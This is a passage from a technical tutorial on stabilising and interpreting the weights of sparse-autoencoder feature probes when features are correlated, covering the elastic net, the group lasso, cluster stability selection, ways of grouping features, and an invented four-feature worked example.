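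They also prove a limit on how far apart the two weights can be. In the notation used here, it is

$$|w_1 - w_2| \le \frac{\mathrm{sd}(y)\,\sqrt{2(1 - r)}}{\lambda_2}$$

To see why, take two features with positive weights. At the minimum, each feature's covariance with the residuals equals $\lambda + \lambda_2 w_j$. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that $\lambda_2(w_1 - w_2)$ equals the covariance of $z_1 - z_2$ with the residuals, which can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. The standard deviation of $z_1 - z_2$ is $\sqrt{2(1-r)}$, and the residuals' standard deviation is at most the label's.

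With the settings in the table and a label with a standard deviation of 1, the limit at a correlation of 0.95 is 0.63, far above the actual differences of 0.018 and 0.036. At a correlation of 0.999, the limit falls to 0.09.

Zou and Hastie's theorem covers only weights with the same sign. Zhou (2013), in *On grouping effect of elastic net*, showed that the same limit holds when the signs differ, and tightened it for models that fit the data well. *Sparse Learning and Class Probability Estimation with Weighted Support Vector Machines* (2023) gives a similar limit for any loss whose slope is bounded. Logistic loss qualifies because its slope with respect to the log-odds never exceeds 1 in absolute value. For an ordinary logistic probe, the same subtraction shows that the two weights differ by at most the mean of $|z_1 - z_2|$ divided by $\lambda_2$.

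### What the extra stability costs

The elastic net also makes opposite signs less likely. For covariances of 0.50 and 0.45 and an L1 penalty of 0.01, the lasso weights were (0.544, −0.056). Adding an L2 penalty of 0.5 changes them to (0.235, 0.144).

Removing a negative weight is an improvement if the weight is noise, but an L2 penalty can also remove a correct negative weight. In the table of 200 comments, formal address is positively correlated with civility overall but negatively correlated with it once thanks is held fixed. Without a penalty, a squared-error probe on the standardised features gives formal address a weight of −0.05. Any L2 penalty above about 0.28 makes the weight positive, and a penalty of 0.5 gives +0.01.

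Zou and Hastie explain the change by showing that their rescaled elastic net is equivalent to a lasso in which every correlation between features is divided by $1 + \lambda_2$. A correlation of 0.95 becomes 0.63 when $\lambda_2$ is 0.5. As $\lambda_2$ grows, the correlations shrink to zero and each feature's weight comes to depend only on its own covariance with the label. The weights thus move from measuring conditional associations towards measuring marginal ones, and part of their stability comes from this change in what they measure.

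The elastic net estimated the weights better but predicted worse in the simulation that Bratsberg and colleagues reran in 2025. The simulation's design favours the elastic net. Each hidden variable has three noisy copies, one with its sign reversed, and the best weights on the copies of the more important variable are about 0.33, −0.33 and 0.33. The elastic net's penalty favours weights of equal size, which is close to correct here but would be wrong if one of the copies had a separate effect.

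The difference between prediction and estimation also matters when choosing the penalties. One practitioner trained an elastic-net probe on SAE features to separate sentences about AI and computers from sentences about people and manual work, using 64 pairs of sentences. Cross-validation over the mix of L1 and L2 penalties selected pure L1, so the resulting probe was a lasso, with non-zero weights on 82 features. Features for technical terms in software and in engineering had positive weights, but one for "technical processes and methodologies" had a negative weight. Similar descriptions don't prove that the features are correlated, but the probe had no L2 penalty to make correlated features share weight. Getting related features to share weight requires fixing the L2 penalty above zero instead of choosing it by predictive accuracy.

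### Selecting whole groups

Another approach is to group related features in advance and penalize each group as a whole. The group lasso does this, so either every feature in a group gets a non-zero weight or none does. Its usual penalty for a group of *m* features is $\lambda\sqrt{m}$ times the square root of the sum of their squared weights.

Bühlmann, Rütimann and colleagues (2012), in *Correlated variables in regression*, recommend a different version for strongly correlated features. If $T_g$ is the group total on each text, it minimises

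$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{mean}\Big(y - \sum_g T_g\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_g \sqrt{m_g}\;\mathrm{rms}(T_g)$$

where rms is the root mean square over the texts. The penalty depends only on what the group contributes to the predictions, so it doesn't matter how the features inside the group are scaled or combined.

That is a good property for choosing groups, but it leaves the weights inside a group unprotected. With only one group in the model, the weights are those of an unpenalised fit multiplied by a common factor. For the pair with covariances of 0.50 and 0.45, the three penalties give quite different weights at λ = 0.1:

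| Penalty | Weights |
|---|---|
| Lasso | (0.400, 0) |
| Usual group lasso | (0.239, 0.148) |
| Group lasso on the group total | (0.536, −0.185) |

The version that Bühlmann and colleagues recommend brings back a negative weight that the ordinary lasso had removed. They wanted to avoid missing relevant features, even if that meant including some irrelevant ones, and the method does this. But it could be worse than the ordinary lasso for reading the signs of individual features.

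Their second method avoids the problem by giving each group a single weight. It replaces each group with the average of its features, called the cluster representative, and fits an ordinary lasso to the representatives. For samples with covariances of (0.50, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51), the average of the two features gets a weight of 0.405 in the first and 0.410 in the second. Each weight equals the sum of the two features' weights in the original lasso solution, without a split between the features that could be misread.

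Features with opposite orientations, like the copies in the simulation above, cancel when averaged unless one is reversed first. This should rarely be a problem for near-duplicate SAE features because their activations can't be negative. Scaling is more of a concern when a concept is split across several features. If "grateful" occurs in 1% of comments and "cheers" in 0.1%, standardising both before averaging makes one occurrence of "cheers" count about three times as much as one of "grateful". Adding the raw activations avoids this if the features fire at similar strengths.

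### Counting selections by group

Faletto and Bien proposed cluster stability selection to fix vote splitting. It still fits the lasso on the original features, but counts how often the lasso selects at least one feature from each group, instead of how often it selects each feature. In the earlier example, each of the four interchangeable features missed the threshold, but as a group they would have a frequency of 100%.

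For later predictions, each selected group becomes one weighted average of its members. Faletto and Bien compare three ways to set the weights:

- **Weighted:** each member's weight is proportional to how often the lasso selected it.
- **Simple:** all members have equal weights.
- **Sparse:** only the most frequently selected member counts.

If the members are noisy copies of one hidden signal, with independent noise, the ideal weights are provably inversely proportional to the noise variances. A copy whose correlation with the signal is 0.9 should get about 13 times the weight of one whose correlation is 0.5. Selection frequencies are only a rough substitute for these weights, but they tend to be higher for the less noisy copies.

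Faletto and Bien tested the method on the earlier simulation with ten proxies and gave it the correct groups. Even the sparse version predicted better than the lasso and ordinary stability selection. It also slightly outperformed a method that keeps the member of each group most correlated with the label. Simple averaging predicted even better and was more stable and more accurate than a lasso fitted to cluster representatives.

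For most model sizes, though, ordinary stability selection was the most stable method, because it consistently left out every proxy for the most important variable. A high stability score therefore doesn't show that a method has found the right features. Weighting by selection frequency gave the best predictions in another simulation, where five proxies had correlations of 0.9 with the hidden variable and ten had correlations of 0.5.

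They also used real genetic data from 1,058 samples of the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*. The features were 1,000 positions in its genome, where neighbouring positions are often highly correlated, and the target was the logarithm of flowering time. They randomly split the data 100 times into sets for selecting features, fitting the model and testing it. The weighted version produced the most accurate model. The two averaging versions were also the most stable around the model sizes that predicted best, 20 to 35.

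These results are encouraging for prediction, but the method ignores signs. A fit that gives one member a positive weight and a fit that gives another a negative weight both count as selecting the group. Recording the sign of the group's average contribution in every fit fixes this, as signed selection frequency does for single features.

Group size can also affect how often a group is selected. If a lasso selects each of ten irrelevant features in 1/16 of fits, independently of one another, it selects at least one of them in 48% of fits. Shah and Samworth's bound applies to any grouping of features, but it limits the selection of groups that rarely enter a fit, and a large group of irrelevant features may enter quite often. The selection frequencies of large and small groups are therefore not directly comparable.

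*Stability Feature Selection using Cluster Representative LASSO* (Gauraha, 2016) first groups the features and forms a representative for each group, then runs stability selection on the representatives. Each group therefore has one candidate, which removes the advantage of group size, but two members with opposite effects can cancel out before the lasso is fitted.

### Stability without fixed groups

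Counting by group works well when features form tight, separate clusters, but SAE features may not. For example, if a parent feature's activation equals the sum of three token-specific variants that each occur in 1% of texts, its correlation with each variant is only 0.57, even though the three together reproduce it exactly.

Zhang, Bien and Taeb (2025), in *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors*, handle such cases by comparing what sets of features can express. For a single feature, they take each half-sample fit in turn and calculate how much of the feature's variance the selected features explain. The average over all fits is the feature's stability. Suppose that two features have a correlation of 0.95 and each is the only feature selected in half of the fits. Ordinary stability selection gives each a score of 0.5. The new score is

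$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.95^2 = 0.95$$

A parent also scores 1 in any fit that selects all three of its variants, even if no fit selects the parent itself.

The method defines the stability of a set of features as that of the worst-supported combination of its members. The two near-duplicates together have a stability of (1 − 0.95)/2 = 0.025, because no fit supports the difference between them. The method therefore reports two alternative models, one with each feature, and doesn't combine them. It can also identify substitutes, which are sets of features that capture nearly the same part of the label when added to the rest of the model.

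In simulations, the method had the lowest prediction and false positive errors of the stability methods Zhang and colleagues compared, and it selected the most consistent sets. On gene expression data, it predicted about as well as the other methods or better, but selected more features. The score for a single feature uses squared correlations, so it has no sign. It can show that two SAE features are interchangeable, but not whether either is evidence for the label.

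Group structure also matters when measuring stability. Suppose one fit selects features A and C and another selects B and C, where A and B are near-duplicates. The two fits share one of the three features selected between them, an overlap of 33%, although they use almost the same information. Under the index that Faletto and Bien used to compare methods, such a swap also counts as disagreement.

*Robust Selection Stability Estimation in Correlated Spaces* (Hamer and Dupont, 2021) proposes a stability index that allows for correlated features sharing a contribution. It matches the features selected in different fits to find which ones play the same role. Matching is used because whether two features share a contribution depends on the rest of the model as well as on their correlation. Hamer and Dupont report more robust estimates than existing indices give on simulated data and on two kinds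 of biological data. For an SAE probe, a low score on an ordinary stability index and a high score on this one would suggest that the fits mostly disagree about which near-duplicate to use.

### Forming groups of SAE features

All the group methods require a choice of which features to group. For near-duplicates, the natural criterion is how strongly their activations correlate on the same kind of input that the probe uses. For example, if the probe averages activations over whole comments, the correlations should come from those averages.

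There is no standard correlation cut-off for grouping features. One guide is the number of texts needed to separate two features' weights, which in the earlier formulas is (1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*) times the number needed to estimate their sum. That is 3 times as many texts at a correlation of 0.5 and 19 times as many at 0.9. Grouping becomes worthwhile when the researcher can't get that many texts.

The rule for joining features matters as much as the cut-off. In the plant data, Faletto and Bien joined two groups whenever any feature in one had an absolute correlation above 0.5 with any feature in the other. This rule can form chains. If A and B have a correlation of 0.6, and so do B and C, all three end up in the same group, even though the correlation between A and C could be as low as −0.28. Bühlmann and colleagues consider a rule based on the average correlation between groups, which makes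 long chains less likely.

Their preferred rule uses canonical correlation, the highest correlation between any weighted sum of one group's features and any weighted sum of another's. It can detect when a parent feature equals the sum of its children. But when two groups together have more features than there are texts, their canonical correlation is typically 1 whether or not the groups are related. This makes the rule hard to use on a whole SAE dictionary, though it could work on a short list of candidate features.

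Activation correlation misses split concepts whose fragments fire on different inputs, such as the earlier "grateful" and "thankful" features. Decoder similarity can find these fragments if their directions are close, and it can also find absorption. If a child feature that has absorbed its parent has a decoder direction that is an equal mixture of orthogonal parent and child directions, its cosine similarity with each is about 0.71. Two children that have absorbed the same parent in this way have a similarity of 0.5 with each other.

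The similarity can be much lower in real cases. If the child's direction contains a quarter as much of the parent's direction as of its own, the similarity is 0.24. For the "short" feature that Chanin and colleagues studied, it was half that. A cut-off of 0.7 would miss these cases, while a very low one would include many loosely related features. Decoder similarity is best used to list candidates, which someone then checks by reading the texts on which each feature fires. A sign of absorption is that the parent fails to fire on exactly those examples of its concept where the child fires.

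The researcher must form the groups without using the labels, or form them on separate data. Bühlmann and colleagues infer their groups from the features alone. Grouping features by their fitted weights can make irrelevant features look predictive. Among 20 uncorrelated features that are unrelated to the label, about ten will have positive weights by chance. If someone groups those ten because their weights are all positive, the expected total is about 8 times the standard error of a single weight, but the standard error of the total is only about 3.2 times that of a single weight. The total would therefore look clearly positive.

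This restriction has little downside in practice. Estimating correlations between features doesn't require labels, so a researcher can use far more texts than were used for the probe. This is particularly helpful for rare features, which may fire only once or twice in the labelled texts.

### When members have opposite effects

The main objection to grouping is that it can hide a real difference between features. Averaging a group assumes that all its members affect the prediction in the same direction. *Efficient Clustering of Correlated Variables and Variable Selection in High-Dimensional Linear Models* (2016) recommends cluster representatives when the members' true weights have the same sign, and the group lasso when the weights nearly cancel. But a researcher usually doesn't know the true signs, and may be using the probe to find them.

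It is better to keep a group's members separate in the fit and report both the group total and a within-group contrast, which measures how differently the members behave. For two near-duplicates, the contrast is the difference between their standardised weights. The weights have opposite signs only if this difference is larger in absolute value than their sum.

When features are split or absorbed, comparing texts is more useful than comparing weights. In the earlier gratitude example, absorption changed the weight on "thanks" from −1.35 to +3.04. But in both dictionaries, the group total is +3.04 on comments with "thanks" and +4.39 on comments with other expressions of gratitude, a difference of −1.35. With either dictionary, a researcher can therefore use the total to compare "thanks" with no gratitude, and the difference to compare it with other gratitude.

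The contrast should come from a refit with little or no penalty, which is safer than an elastic net or a lasso. With a correlation of 0.95 and an L2 penalty of 0.5, the elastic net shrinks a real difference between the two weights to about 9% of its size, while the sum keeps about 80% before the L1 penalty acts. A small contrast would then mainly reflect the penalty. A lasso can set one weight to zero, which makes the contrast equal to the whole sum.

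One possible procedure is:

1. **Form the groups** on unlabelled texts, using activation correlation for near-duplicates and decoder similarity for split or absorbed features. Fix them before looking at any probe weights.
2. **Divide the labelled texts** into a selection set and an estimation set, keeping related texts together.
3. **Select groups** by fitting the L1 probe to many halves of the selection set. Keep the groups that have a member in at least, say, 75% of the fits.
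4. **Refit the probe** on the estimation set, using every member of the selected groups and little or no penalty.
5. **Calculate the group total and the contrast** for each group.
6. **Repeat steps 4 and 5** on several hundred bootstrap samples of the estimation set, and report the middle 95% of the results for each quantity.
7. **Repeat everything with another SAE** if one from a different seed is available.

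If the interval for the total excludes zero but the interval for the contrast includes it, the researcher can make a claim about the group but not about differences between its members. If both exclude zero, the members behave differently in this probe, and the report should show the total for each kind of text. Groups with more than two members have several contrasts, so the intervals need a correction for multiple comparisons. Exact duplicates have no identifiable contrast. A logistic refit may need a small L2 penalty if a rare feature fires only on texts with the same label.

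No published study appears to have tested group totals and contrasts together on an SAE probe, though researchers have studied parts of this procedure separately. They have measured activation correlation and decoder similarity in trained SAEs, but mainly to compare features rather than to group a probe's inputs. Freeman and colleagues bootstrapped the signs of SAE feature weights, but with an L2 penalty and without groups. The evidence for the group lasso, cluster representatives, cluster stability selection and the subspace method comes from general statistics, mostly theory, simulations and genetic data. The formulas show why group totals and contrasts should be more stable than individual weights when the groups are right, but not how often a researcher can find the right groups in a real dictionary.

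### An invented example with four features

Suppose that a probe predicts a numerical civility rating instead of a yes/no label, which makes the uncertainty easy to calculate. The estimation set has 1,000 comments and the ratings contain independent noise with variance 1. Steps 1 to 3 have produced two groups:

- **Gratitude:** features A and B are near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.95. Both are standardised and uncorrelated with the other group.
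- **Politeness:** feature C fires at strength 1 on 300 comments with polite phrasing. Feature D fires at strength 1 on the 100 of those comments that contain "with all due respect".

The unpenalised refit gives A a weight of 0.33, B 0.07, C 0.60 and D −0.90. The intervals below are 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which is roughly what a bootstrap would give:

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
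|---|---|---|
| Gratitude total when A and B both rise by one standard deviation | 0.40 | 0.34 to 0.46 |
| Weight of A minus weight of B | 0.26 | −0.13 to 0.65 |
| Politeness total, averaged over the 300 comments | 0.30 | 0.16 to 0.44 |
| Politeness total with "with all due respect" minus total without it | −0.90 | −1.14 to −0.66 |

Taken alone, A has an interval of 0.13 to 0.53, which excludes zero, and B has one of −0.13 to 0.27, which includes it. The contrast shows that the data still don't support treating only A as evidence of civility, so the researcher should report only that gratitude raises the predicted rating.

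The politeness group has to be reported differently. Polite phrasing raises the predicted rating on average, but comments containing "with all due respect" have a total of 0.60 − 0.90 = −0.30, with an interval of −0.51 to −0.09. These comments therefore tend to receive lower ratings than both other polite comments and comments with no polite phrasing.

Combining C and D into one feature would have hidden this. Their sum is 0 on 700 comments, 1 on 200 and 2 on 100, and a probe would give it a weight of 0.05, with an interval of −0.04 to 0.15. In a dictionary where D has absorbed its cases from C, the sum would be 1 on all 300 polite comments and its weight would be 0.30. The combined feature looks almost irrelevant in the first dictionary and clearly positive in the second, although the total and the contrast in the table are the same in both.
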